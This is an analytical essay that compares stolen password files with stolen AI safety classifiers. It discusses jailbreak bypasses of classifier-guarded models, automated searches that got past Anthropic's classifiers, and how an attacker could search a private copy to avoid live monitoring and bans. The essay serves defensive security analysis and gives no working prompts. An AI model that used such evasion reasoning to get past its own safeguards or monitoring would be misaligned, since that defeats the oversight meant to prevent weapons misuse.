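Unlike a correct password, a bypass can lose its value because other tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model discover Log4Shell that month would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same bypass would score zero today, even though the model's behaviour is the same, because every security scanner now detects the flaw.

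The draft works better for bypasses that someone reports than for those a thief keeps secret. A bypass that took months of specialist work scores zero for discoverability, which makes sense if the question is how soon other criminals will have it. But the thief already has it, and the company can't block it because nobody has reported it. Assessors may raise the final level when they think the criteria understate the danger, but only for bypasses they know about.

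### Fingerprints as a middle case

Fingerprint and face recognition fall between passwords and classifiers. Both compare a graded score with a threshold, as a classifier does. *Biometric authentication*, a set of Rutgers course notes, points out that they can't rely on comparing hashes, because two slightly different scans of the same finger would have unrelated hashes.

NIST calls biometric matching "probabilistic" and the other ways of logging in "deterministic". It allows biometric systems a false match rate (the share of strangers accepted) of at most one in 10,000. After five failures in a row, the system must make the user wait at least 30 seconds before each further try, and after 50 it must turn off biometric login. Systems that can detect fakes may allow twice as many failures.

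At the maximum false match rate, and if attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 strangers gets in by trying one finger each is about 0.5 percent. With 10,000 strangers, the chance is 63 percent. The attempt limit therefore matters for the same reason it does at a login page, and someone who could test fingerprints against a private copy would not face that limit.

But the one-in-10,000 rate applies to strangers who make no effort to imitate the owner. For people who present a fake, NIST recommends that tests show an acceptance rate below 7 percent, a limit 700 times as high. A safety classifier's error rate on ordinary traffic is likewise a poor guide to how it will perform against someone trying to get past it.

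Fingerprints also resemble classifiers in being hard to reset. NIST doesn't regard them as secrets, since people leave them on the things they touch. Rutgers notes that a person has the same fingerprints for every service and can't change them after a theft. Partly for these reasons, NIST allows biometrics only together with a physical device, such as the owner's phone.

Like a password match, though, a fingerprint match is rare and gives the attacker what they were after, since the fingerprint reader rejects nearly everyone. A classifier accepts nearly everything, most of it harmless, and an attacker whose request passes still needs a useful answer from another model, which has to do the dangerous part. A pass is uninformative for these two reasons, and a graded score and a lack of secrets would not make it so by themselves.

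### When the classifier is the last barrier

All of this assumes that the attacker has no reliable way to make the guarded model answer well. Some attackers may already have one, and they need only get an input past the classifier. In the worked example, where one input in 100 passes, every input that passes would then succeed. Someone with a copy of the classifier could find such an input in private and then send a single request to the live service, as Dana's thief sends a single login.

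This is a realistic starting point, because refusals are the easier barrier to get past. Shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5, a well-known bypass finder known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken its safeguards. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that nearly all language models had long been vulnerable to being coaxed past their refusals. The company said its strongest protections were separate classifiers, which kept working when someone overcame the refusals. It also said that some of the published answers had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information that was already publicly available.

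Anthropic's reply supports both sides of the comparison. On Anthropic's reading, Pliny had got answers but no meaningful help, which shows that getting an answer is not the same as succeeding. But by stressing that the classifiers work independently, Anthropic also implied that they provide most of the protection against the worst dangers. Cunningham and colleagues take the same view. They compared classifiers that were guarding two different Claude models, and did not expect the difference in models to affect the result much, because earlier tests had shown that the strength of the whole system depends mainly on the classifier.

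An attacker still has to satisfy all three conditions in the same exchange. A change that gets a request past the classifier may also make the answer worse, and Zhu and colleagues found that it often does. They combined each bypass with 25 harmful biology requests, checked how many of the resulting exchanges Anthropic's latest classifier let through, and compared this with how much the bypass lowered the model's accuracy on the science questions. Most bypasses hardly ever got through. Some complex ones got through between 52 and 92 percent of the time but lowered the model's accuracy by about a third.

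One method, an automated search like those UK AISI had reported in February, got past the classifiers while preserving most of the models' accuracy. On the three models that Anthropic guards with these classifiers, 92 to 100 percent of its exchanges passed, and the models lost less than 5 percent of their accuracy. Bypasses that lowered the classifier's score further did not reduce accuracy any further.

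The experiment doesn't quite show complete success, because Zhu and colleagues measured passes on harmful requests and accuracy on harmless ones, but didn't check whether the answers to the harmful requests were correct. An exchange in which Claude declined could also have counted as a pass, since the answer would have contained little to block. Even so, a developer would be unwise to assume that whatever gets past the classifier will ruin the answer.

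The researchers ran the search from the outside, against the classifiers on Anthropic's live service, so the method did not depend on a stolen classifier. A copy would be most useful to an attacker whom Anthropic would otherwise ban early in such a search.

The comparison with passwords is closest for a skilled attacker who can already get the guarded model to comply, can judge its answers, and is held back mainly by the classifier and the limits around it. It is a poor guide for a beginner who has only a copied classifier, because they could find thousands of inputs that pass it and still have no useful answer.

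The table lists the differences and whom each one favours, compared with the theft of a password file.

| Question | Password hash | Safety classifier | Whom the difference favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does a positive result confirm? | The guess is the password | This classifier would not block the input | Defender |
| What else does the attacker need? | Nothing, unless the site makes a further check | An answer from the guarded model that is correct and useful | Defender, but less so as models improve |
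| Can the attacker recognise success? | Yes, the account opens | Often only with expert knowledge | Defender |
| What does a near miss reveal? | Only that the guess was wrong | How far the score is from the threshold | Attacker |
| How many inputs work? | One for each account, or a few if the site forgives typing slips | An unknown number of bypasses | Attacker |
| Who can use what the attacker finds? | Anyone, but only on that account | Anyone, from any account | Attacker, especially if the bypass is universal |
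| Can the defender reset it? | Yes, with a new password | Only by retraining, which may leave other bypasses | Attacker |
| What is a success worth? | Access to everything the password protects | Anything from harmless material to a wide range of dangerous help | Defender if the bypass is minor or narrow, attacker if it is universal |

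## Would a bypass found on a copy work on the live service?

Suppose the online shop switches to a slower hash function a month after the theft. Dana's password still opens her account, because the shop has changed only how it stores the password. A thief who has worked out the password can use it until Dana changes it.

A bypass found on a copied classifier is less dependable than a password cracked from a stolen file. The copy stays as it was on the day of the theft, while the company can keep changing the live classifier and the systems around it. The thief may learn of these changes only when a request that passed the copy fails on the live service.

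### What may have changed since the theft

The threshold is the easiest thing to change because a company can move it without retraining anything. The altered bank page that got past Chrome's older phishing filter scored 0.2784, and the filter's threshold was 0.5. Google could have caught that page by lowering the threshold to 0.27, but a page that scored 0.05 would still have passed, and Chrome would have warned users about more harmless pages.

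Retraining changes the classifier's weights, so it can change any verdict in either direction. How many old bypasses still work depends on why the classifier was retrained. Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026 to let more harmless questions through, so an input that had passed the stricter launch version had no obvious reason to fail the new one. A classifier retrained to stop a particular kind of attack is much more likely to block old bypasses of that kind.

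The company may also add or rebuild other layers of safeguards. Besides classifiers, Anthropic uses access controls, safety training of the model and monitoring after the fact, and a copied classifier contains none of these. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known bypass on the first system, while on the second an expert had to develop a new one, which took more than seven hours. The institute links such progress to extra layers of safeguards and to companies' efforts to find and fix universal bypasses quickly.

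A copied classifier could be a poor guide to the live service if the company has since redesigned its safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of its classifiers by UK AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce. After the testers found one universal bypass, Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the underlying weakness instead of blocking only that bypass.

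Even if the live classifier still lets the request through, the guarded model may decline to answer it. The company can replace that model too, and a newer version may decline requests that the old one answered.

### How Anthropic replaced a classifier in June 2026

The clearest public example of a company replacing a classifier is the case in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. They found the bypass by sending prompts to Fable 5 itself, without a stolen copy of the classifier.

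Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. The US government's order reached the company on the afternoon of 12 June, and Anthropic shut off the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the government's letter did not explain its concern in any detail. Anthropic had seen a demonstration of the bypass and considered it too narrow to justify recalling a model released to hundreds of millions of people.

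Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway, working with the government, and announced it on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Anthropic reported that the new classifier blocked the technique in the Amazon report in over 99 percent of cases. In a very small share of cases, the model might still give some information, but not enough to help an attacker. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

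If someone had copied the original classifier in June, the Amazon technique would still have passed on the copy in July, but the live service would have blocked it at least 99 times in 100. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of passing, the attacker would have needed an average of 100 live attempts to get one through. On average, 99 of those would have triggered the classifier, and the one that passed might have produced nothing useful.

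The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic said it would keep refining the classifier to reduce these false positives.

The episode shows how quickly the company can replace a classifier once it knows about a bypass. The company also spent some of the 18 days between the order and the announcement reviewing the Amazon report with the government, so training the classifier may have taken only a small part of that time. In Anthropic's earlier test, retraining a classifier on known attacks took less than an hour, although deployment could take days.

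Conditions were unusually favourable for a quick fix. Anthropic had a written report of the bypass, and in the month before the launch it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards by moving staff from other teams. The shutdown of Fable 5 gave it a strong reason to hurry and prevented anyone from using the bypass on the model while it worked on the fix. A company that retrains a classifier while its service is running remains exposed to the bypass until the fix is ready. If an attacker found the bypass on a private copy, the company may not know there is anything to fix.

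The 99 percent figure applies to one technique. *AISN #76*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, describes the bypass as "now addressed". That is reasonable for the technique that Amazon reported, but it is little evidence about other techniques. Anthropic opened a programme through which researchers could report those.

Other bypasses may take longer to fix. Anthropic's draft severity scale lets assessors raise the severity rating of a bypass that has no near-term fix because it exploits a fundamental ability of the model. Google has said that fixing bypasses takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) dispute this in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. They say companies can usually fix a bypass once they learn of it, and that some methods can block a whole class of bypasses after seeing only a few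 examples.

A company that can fix a bypass may not do so. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, reported a universal bypass to SpaceXAI in October 2025, with screenshots of the harmful answers, and received only an automated reply. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers before release, but the companies set their own timelines for updates and don't guarantee that they will act on a finding.

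### How long a copy stays useful

No one has publicly measured how long a copy of a production classifier stays useful to an attacker. The history of Fable 5 shows only how soon a copy can become outdated. A copy of its cybersecurity safeguards from launch day would have differed from the live version after 22 days, and a copy of the biology classifier after 59 days at most. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because the model was more capable, but also reduced the false positives seen at Fable 5's launch. A copy of the older classifier could therefore pass some inputs that the live service blocks and block others that it allows.

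An outdated copy can still be useful if some of the bypasses found on it keep working after the live classifier is replaced. If each bypass has a probability s of surviving each replacement, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of m bypasses still works after k replacements is 1 − (1 − s^k)^m. If s is 10 percent, an invented figure, an attacker with 20 bypasses has an 88 percent chance that at least one survives the first replacement, but only an 18 percent chance that at least one survives a second.

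Real bypasses would often fail together, because retraining that blocks one will often block others like it. An attacker with twenty variations on one idea may therefore have only a slightly better chance of getting through than an attacker with a single bypass.

Anthropic's test on attacks from earlier red-teaming gives a rough idea of what share of bypasses would still work on the live service. Training on the older attacks cut the later ones' success rate to about a twentieth of its previous level. But the later attacks may have resembled ones Anthropic had already seen. Bypasses from a private search might be less familiar, so more of them might still work.

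A company could measure this directly by keeping old versions of its classifier, collecting the bypasses testers found on each one, and trying them on every later version. Anthropic should have much of the material, because it gave British and American government testers several versions of its classifiers, including prototypes, and they found weaknesses both before and after release. Its account of that work doesn't give the number of bypasses found on one version that still worked on the next.

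The closest public research, *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), tests how well a detector keeps working as people invent new bypasses. For a stolen copy, the question is instead how well old bypasses keep working as the company changes its detector. The paper introduces a collection of 3,900 bypasses and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023, and proposes retraining the detector continuously on its own labels because human labels are expensive. Privacy restrictions prevented the project from using AI companies' real traffic.

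Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organisation that would publish figures on bypasses, including how long each model's developer takes to fix them. The fix times would measure how long a bypass lasts after someone reports it, but not how long an attacker kept it secret, which could be much longer.

Copies of published classifiers may go out of date more slowly. A small company that protects its chatbot with an unmodified copy of Llama Guard may leave the same version running for years, and an attacker's download would match it the whole time. UK AISI points out that developers can't patch weaknesses in models whose weights are public, because the developers no longer host them. By contrast, a company whose private classifier is stolen can still update the live version, which the thief has to get past.

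An attacker might also try a bypass on another company's service. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that hijacked more robust AI agents were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but not the other way around. Those attacks made agents follow an outsider's instructions and did not target safety classifiers, so this pattern may not hold for bypasses found on a copy.

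### The attempt on the live service

To get any help from the guarded model, the attacker must eventually send the bypass to the live service, just as a password thief must log in. The request comes from an account the company can watch, limit or close.

An attacker with a copy needs far fewer live requests. In the earlier worked example, which assumed the copy was up to date, having a copy reduced the number of live requests per success from about 10,000 to 100, and none of those 100 triggered the classifier. Suppose the company has since retrained its classifier, so that it blocks half of the inputs that pass the copy, and the other half are as likely to succeed as before. The attacker then needs about 200 live requests per success, and 100 of them trigger the classifier.

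If the company closes accounts after 20 blocked requests, the attacker would lose five accounts. This is a small loss, but the company would now have 100 flags to investigate, when it would have had none if the attacker's copy were up to date. Retraining can therefore restore some of the warning the company lost through the theft, even if it doesn't know about the theft.

If the copy still matches the live classifier, the company has to recognise the attack among requests the classifier has let through. Anthropic can search its 30 days of stored traffic for such attacks, though it said in a June statement that keeping this data has hurt its standing with customers.

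Monitoring works better against a long project than against a single question. Someone who needs help for several weeks has to keep returning to the service, so the company has more requests to connect and more chances to close the account before the project is finished. Getting a single answer may take only a few requests, too few for batch-level monitoring to find a pattern, and the user keeps the answer even if the company later closes the account.

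Each use of a bypass also risks exposing it. If the company notices one successful exchange in its records, it can train the classifier to block the technique for everyone, including anyone the attacker has shared it with. An attacker therefore has a reason to save a good bypass for something important, which would leave the company with even fewer requests to study.

Anthropic has promised to begin deploying preliminary measures against the most severe bypasses as soon as it confirms how serious they are. It is also setting up a team to watch the main channels for reports around the clock. If nobody reports a bypass, Anthropic first has to find it in its own traffic, and by then the attacker may already have an answer from the model.

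## Which password defences carry over to safety classifiers?

A shop can prepare for the theft of its password file by slowing down every guess, storing part of the secret elsewhere, or setting an alarm that goes off when the thief tries to log in. An AI company can try the same defences with a classifier, but several of them depend on features that only passwords have.

| Password defence | What it does after a theft | Nearest counterpart for a classifier | How well it carries over |
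|---|---|---|---|
| Slow hashing | Makes every guess take longer | A classifier that needs more computing | Badly |
| Salting | Stops work on one account from helping with another | Different classifiers for different customers | Partly, but running several together works better |
| Keyed hashing | Makes the file useless without a separate secret key | Weights that only protected hardware can decrypt, or a classifier that needs the guarded model | Well in protected hardware, otherwise partly |
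| Decoy passwords | Raise an alarm when the thief uses one | Fake classifier weights | Partly |
| Second factor | Makes a correct password insufficient | Identity checks and vetted access | Well, if the company controls exemptions |
| Password reset | Makes cracked passwords useless | Retraining the classifier | Partly |

### Slow hashing

Slow hashing is practical because customers log in rarely and a single hash takes very little computation. A site can repeat the hash 100,000 times at each login and customers will hardly notice the delay.

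A classifier runs on every exchange, so a developer who makes it ten times slower needs ten times as much computing to run it on the same traffic. The 2025 version of Anthropic's classifiers added 23.7 percent to the computing used. If it had needed ten times as much, it would have added 237 percent, and each answer would have taken more than three times as much computing as one with no classifier.

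Slowing the classifier down would gain the developer little. Suppose, for illustration, that a thief's hardware can run a copied classifier ten times a second. UK AISI's search of Anthropic's classifiers took about 660,000 queries, which the thief could make in about 18 hours, or about a week if the classifier were ten times slower. Slow hashing can protect a good password because the thief may need a hundred trillion guesses to find it. A similar slowdown does much less against a search that could succeed within a million attempts.

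Two-stage systems allow a version of this defence that uses less computing. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built without a probe, only about 10 percent of traffic reached the second stage, and the first stage used about 77 percent of the computing. A probe needs almost no computing, so when it does the first check, the second stage accounts for nearly all of the system's use. Making only that stage ten times slower would raise the system's use from about 1 percent of Claude Opus 4's computing to about 10 percent. Most honest users would see no delay, because their exchanges never reach the second stage, while every attempt that the system blocks has to go through it.

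Even then, the developer would do better to use the extra computing to improve accuracy. The repetitions in a slow hash only take up time, whereas a larger classifier can use that time to catch more attacks. But larger classifiers cost more to run, which gives developers a reason to choose smaller ones. In 2025 Anthropic said that the classifiers it deployed were smaller than those in its public challenge and might be easier to break.

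### Salting

Salts force a thief to attack each account separately. The counterpart would be to train several versions of a classifier and assign different customers to different versions. A bypass found on a copy of one version might then fail on the others.

There is some evidence that classifiers built in different ways make different mistakes. The probe and the separate classifier in Anthropic's newer system do, but the probe reads the guarded model's activations and the classifier reads text. Two versions of a classifier that read the same text and learned from the same examples would probably share many more weaknesses.

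If a company has two classifiers with different weaknesses, it gets more protection by running both on every exchange than by dividing its customers between them. Suppose a bypass found on a copy of classifier A has a 40 percent chance of also getting past classifier B. If half the customers have A and half have B, the bypass works on half the accounts and may work on the rest. If the company runs both and blocks whatever either one flags, the bypass has a 40 percent chance of working at all. However, the company pays to run two classifiers on every exchange and blocks every harmless request that either one misjudges.

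Salting forces a thief to attack accounts one at a time, even if the thief has every salt in the file. Using several versions of a classifier doesn't impose the same limit on a thief who steals them all, because the thief can test each input against every version.

If versions differ between deployments, an attacker can also look for the weakest one. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) instead describes classifier guards that are consistent across environments, including those of outside partners. Under this policy, no customer gets a weaker classifier, but one stolen copy matches the classifier used everywhere.

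### Keyed hashing

Keyed hashing adds a second secret. After hashing Dana's password with her salt, the shop runs the result and a random key through another function and stores only the final output. NIST recommends keeping this key apart from the hashes in protected hardware, such as a hardware security module, which does the calculation internally and does not release the key.

A thief who has the file but not the key can't check any guesses. Even if Dana's password is "sunshine", the thief can't compute what the shop would have stored for it without also guessing the key. A random 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^38 possible values, while one processor in the 2014 estimate could make about 10^17 guesses in four months. NIST considers guessing impractical as long as the key stays secret.

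An activation probe already has some of this protection, because it can't produce a score without the guarded model, which takes the place of the key. A probe can fit in less than a megabyte, while RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights says that frontier models, the most capable of their time, take up terabytes of storage.

The guarded model is a worse key than a shop's in other respects. A shop generates its key at random and uses it only to protect passwords. An AI company trains its guarded model at great expense and runs it in many places, so it can't replace the model just because a probe has leaked. If the company has published the model's weights, as Google has for Gemma 3 27B, the key is public.

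Combining a probe with a standalone classifier gives only part of the protection that a secret key gives password hashes. A thief who copies just the classifier can't compute the live system's verdict, but still learns far more than someone who has keyed hashes without the key.

The written policy that a site gives gpt-oss-safeguard could also serve as a key, but a thief can partly guess it, so it is more like a weak password than a random key. RAND similarly suggests adding private text before each user's prompt to a guarded model. A thief without that text might still get nearly the right score from the classifier, whereas a wrong key completely changes the output of a keyed hash.

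#### Protected hardware

Confidential computing is the closest counterpart to a hardware security module. The company encrypts the weights, and the processor decrypts them only inside a protected area that other software on the machine can't read. RAND recommends this for frontier models, and although it considers the measure harder to adopt than its other urgent recommendations, it found strong agreement in the industry that companies should adopt it. RAND also calls for new hardware that would hold a model's weights, take inputs from other machines and return answers, much as a security module does with a key.

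If a classifier ran only on such hardware, a thief who copied the encrypted file could not run searches against it. An intruder inside the company's network might still send inputs to the device and read the scores, but the company could count and refuse those requests, which it cannot do with a thief's private copy. RAND's recommendations include a cap on how many times anyone can run a model with the same login details.

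Protecting a classifier in secure hardware takes more computation than protecting a password key. A security module does one small calculation per login, while the classifier's whole network would have to run inside the protected area on every exchange. A standalone classifier is much smaller than the model it guards, though, so a company might find it easier to protect the classifier before the model.

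### Decoy passwords

Slow hashing, salts and keys are all meant to stop the search. In *Honeywords*, Juels and Rivest (2013) assumed that the thief had already finished the search and knew most of the passwords in the file. They wanted an alarm to go off when the thief tried to log in.

Juels and Rivest's system stores 20 hashes for Dana instead of one. One is the hash of her real password, and the other 19 are hashes of decoys that the system invented, called honeywords. Dana doesn't need to know they exist. A separate, well-protected server, the honeychecker, stores only the position of the real password's hash among the 20, for example 7.

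When someone types a password under Dana's name, the shop checks whether it matches any of the 20 hashes. If it matches none, the login fails as usual. If it matches number 12, the shop sends "Dana, 12" to the honeychecker, which raises an alarm because Dana's real password is number 7. The shop can then lock the account, trace the login, or let the thief into a fake system and watch.

A thief who has worked out all 20 passwords has at best a 5 percent chance of choosing the real one, if the decoys look as plausible as it does. Less convincing decoys can still help catch a thief who tries several accounts. If each login with a stolen password has a 25 percent chance of setting off the alarm, a thief who tries ten accounts has a 94 percent chance of setting it off at least once.

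The honeychecker needs to be a separate machine because a thief who can copy the password file can probably copy anything else on the same server. Stealing only the honeychecker's data reveals no passwords. A thief who has both can ignore the decoys, but is no better off than if the shop had never used them.

#### Decoys for a classifier

An AI company whose classifier has been stolen needs this kind of alarm even more than a shop does, because it may have no other way to discover the theft. In October 2024, Anthropic described plans for a partial counterpart. It said it would install honeypots, which are traps for intruders, including fake model weights. Its 2025 security report lists honeypots among the measures it uses, and RAND also recommends them.

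Fake weights detect a break-in by triggering an alarm when an intruder opens or copies them. A decoy password triggers an alarm later, when the thief tries to use it after finding it in the search. Fake weights don't detect a thief who copies the real classifier without opening or copying the fake one.

In principle, a company could make a fake classifier that also works at the later stage, by giving a working model deliberate weaknesses that the live classifier does not share. Anyone who searched the fake would find inputs that pass it. The live service would block those inputs and recognise that they came from the fake, which would alert the company to the theft.

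Such a trap would be harder to build than a list of honeywords. Dana almost never types one of her decoys by accident, but an AI service handles a wide variety of harmless text, some of which may resemble the planted weaknesses. If the service has 100 million exchanges a day and one in ten million sets off the trap by chance, the company gets ten false alarms a day. A shop can put decoys in its real password file, but the company can't plant the weaknesses in its live classifier, because any attacker could then use them.

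### Second factors

If the shop also asks for a code from Dana's phone, a thief with the right password still can't log in. This defence works even if the password file is stolen. An identity check has the same advantage for an AI company, since copying the classifier doesn't give the thief the passport needed to pass the check.

The code shows that the person logging in probably has Dana's phone, and only Dana should have access to her account. A passport shows who a chatbot user is but not what they intend to do, though asking for one may discourage people who fear being traced.

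Anthropic's vetted access is even less like a second factor. A shop asks for a code as well as a password, but Anthropic lets some vetted organisations skip certain classifier checks. The vetting covers whether an organisation is legitimate, how it protects its systems, and whether it has followed Anthropic's policies. This access helps researchers whose honest work resembles weapons development. Anthropic continues to monitor these organisations and can turn the classifiers back on.

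An attacker who steals an exempt organisation's API key, the code its software uses to log in, may not need a bypass or a copied classifier. The outside firms that Anthropic pays to watch black markets also look for leaked keys, particularly those of exempt organisations.

Two cases from 2026 show how access meant for trusted people can spread. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, describes a reported breach in April in which an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access given to a contractor, on the day Anthropic began a limited release of the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in filtering that Anthropic disclosed in August. The number of chats doesn't show how many were dangerous, but guarding a classifier's weights doesn't protect chats for which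 the classifier is switched off.

Identity checks would work more like second factors if a company required them in addition to the classifier for its most dangerous capabilities. An attacker with a copied classifier would then still need an approved identity. But the company would have to check or turn away many honest users who now get answers without showing ID.

### Keeping the file from thieves

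RAND's 2024 report is a detailed public guide to protecting model weights. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says in *Securing AI Model Weights* that the report identifies 38 distinct attack methods. The report sets out five security levels, each for a more capable kind of attacker.

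| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only the most trivial | Commercial security software, basic staff training |
| 2 | Professional hackers who don't focus on one target | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, records of every copy |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted ways to use the weights, honeypots |
| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
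| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated networks for all weights not in public use |

RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach level 5. The experts agreed much more about the first two levels than about the last two. Some thought that weights could never be secure unless a company limited access to a few dozen people at most. Others considered this limit unnecessary or impractical.

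The report covers only the weights of frontier models. It assumes that the models' large size will make theft easier to notice or prevent, which fits classifiers badly. Anthropic relies on model size in its egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can leave the systems where it keeps weights. The company hopes eventually to set the limits so low that it would be very difficult to finish copying a model before someone noticed.

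The smaller the file, the less these limits help. The table assumes a limit of one megabyte a second and uses invented sizes.

| File | Size | Time to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | 2 terabytes | 23 days |
| Standalone classifier | 10 gigabytes | Under 3 hours |
| Activation probe | 1 megabyte | 1 second |

A company that wants to protect its classifiers therefore has to rely more on controls that work for files of any size. Anthropic requires two people to approve access to model weights, and the same rule could cover a classifier. An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, explain why they need them, and get a colleague's permission, which expires after a limited time.

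A classifier also has to run wherever the guarded model runs, including on other companies' cloud services, and each location is another place someone could copy it from. Anthropic requires these cloud providers to have equivalent security controls. In October 2026, Anthropic said it had built prototypes of isolated systems for its main work and planned to run models in isolated environments soon. Running the classifier in the same environment as the model would protect both.

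#### Knowledge that leaks without a file

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to the methods and design knowledge behind AI systems. This knowledge is harder to contain than weights because it exists in code, documents, messages and people's heads. Someone can give it away in a conversation or leave it visible on a screen. The paper lists 44 ways to obtain it, and its main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few people know all of it.

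A classifier falls between these two cases. Its weights are a single file that a company can restrict access to, but many employees may know the rules and training methods behind them. Leaking those is less serious than losing the weights, because an attacker can't compute scores from them, but they could still help the attacker choose which inputs to try.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a company might reasonably choose different security levels for its weights and its methods, depending on their value and the threats they face. It could also set a separate level for classifiers. The right level depends on how much a stolen classifier would help an attacker, not on how much it cost to train.

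### What policies and laws protect

Companies' security policies concentrate on the main model. Anthropic's 2025 security report says its standard focuses on model weights because a thief could run a stolen model without safeguards. Other intellectual property falls under a wider security programme. The standard's controls may also cover Anthropic's classifiers, which are language models with weights, but the stated reason does not apply to a classifier that only produces scores.

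Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats the theft of model weights as a path to catastrophic harm and lists classifiers among the measures that reduce the risk of misuse. A company that thinks of classifiers only as safeguards may overlook the need to secure them too.

California's SB 53, which covers developers of frontier models, also focuses on model weights. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), developers must publish how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfers. They must also describe how they reduce catastrophic risks. This could include describing their classifiers, which is different from describing how they protect the classifiers from theft.

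The same law's definition of critical safety incidents includes the theft of a frontier model's weights if the theft has certain harmful results, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. A small standalone classifier would probably not count as a frontier model, so its theft alone would not meet this part of the definition. Legislation that Anthropic (2026) proposed in June would count the theft of a covered model's weights whatever the result, but the wording still refers to the model and not to its safeguards.

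These definitions make sense if they are meant to stop someone from running a dangerous model without limits. But a regulator who wants to know whether a company's safeguards still work would also need to hear about a stolen classifier. Lawmakers could require a confidential report, which would inform the regulator without telling other attackers that a copy exists.

### Should a classifier be secret?

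In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Engineers apply this principle to security in general, as Morris and Thompson did with UNIX logins.

#### The case for openness

Kerckhoffs's principle suggests that a classifier should withstand attackers who have a copy. If its safety depends on keeping the weights secret, a single leak can make it unsafe, and the company may not know about it. Hashing the features of Chrome's phishing filter did not stop researchers from recovering most of them.

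Publishing a classifier also lets more people test it. Outsiders with a copy of Llama Guard can look for weaknesses without risking a ban, compare it with other classifiers and check its developer's claims. Researchers with a copy of NeuralHash found weaknesses in it before Apple had put the system into use. Criminals may run the same tests on a stolen copy, but they have no reason to report the results.

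Supporters of secrecy can answer that a company doesn't have to publish a classifier to have it tested. It can offer rewards, give government testers special access, or test the classifier itself. In October 2026 Anthropic reported on an automated system that searches for bypasses of its biological weapons classifiers. The company compared the system's results with those from rewards programmes it had run between April and September, using the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the human testers had weeks or months.

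This weakens the argument that a company needs thousands of outsiders to find its classifier's flaws, but it doesn't replace their independence. Anthropic built the system, chose the test and judged the results, and a company can decide not to publish results that make it look bad. Outside testers with private access can provide some of that independence only if they are free to report what they find.

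#### The case for secrecy

Kerckhoffs allowed one secret, the key, and assumed that its owner could change it. A password system fits this well, since a site can publish its hash function and a user can choose a new password. A classifier has no separate key. An attacker wants to search its learned boundary, so publishing the weights would be more like publishing the password file than the hash function.

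A company also can't take back a classifier it has published, though it can publish a secret one later. RAND notes that once a model is public, there is no longer any value in securing particular copies of it.

Secrecy can give the company time to find and fix weaknesses. If attackers have to search for a bypass on the live service, their failed attempts may alert the company. Anthropic said in 2025 that it can often fix a bypass within one to ten days by adjusting its classifiers, while a more fundamental weakness may take weeks or months. Anthropic also leaves details of its protections out of its public reports to avoid helping attackers.

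The automated tests also support this view. A thief who could build a comparable system and run it against a copy of the classifier might find a bypass in two days without sending anything to Anthropic.

The company doesn't know how long secrecy has delayed attackers, because it may notice a theft late, as LastPass did. If it believes its classifier is still secret, it may put off fixing weaknesses that a thief has already found. Secrecy is useful only if the company uses the delay to look for those weaknesses itself.

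#### Publishing the design but not the weights

A company can publish details of its classifier without releasing the weights. Anthropic gives detailed examples of the cybersecurity requests that its classifiers should block, and Cunningham and colleagues published their system's design, its error rates and the number of bypasses testers found. The company keeps the weights private, so outsiders have no copy to search, but researchers can still criticise the design and users can see what the system is supposed to block.

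Keeping a classifier's weights secret follows Kerckhoffs's principle if the weights count as the key. They make a poor key, though, because some bypasses found on the old classifier may still work after retraining, whereas a new random key is unrelated to the one it replaces.

A company has more reason to withhold its classifiers' weights if the classifiers are hard to break from outside. If attackers can easily find bypasses on the live service, as FAR.AI did with Grok 4.5, withholding the weights adds little protection, and outside testing might do more good.

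An AI company can keep its classifier secret and still test it as if an attacker already had it, by giving trusted testers a copy and comparing how long they take to find a bypass with how long similar testers take on the live service. If the copy makes little difference, the company loses little by sharing it with more researchers. If testers with a copy succeed in hours instead of months, safety depends heavily on keeping the classifier secret, and the company should protect it accordingly.
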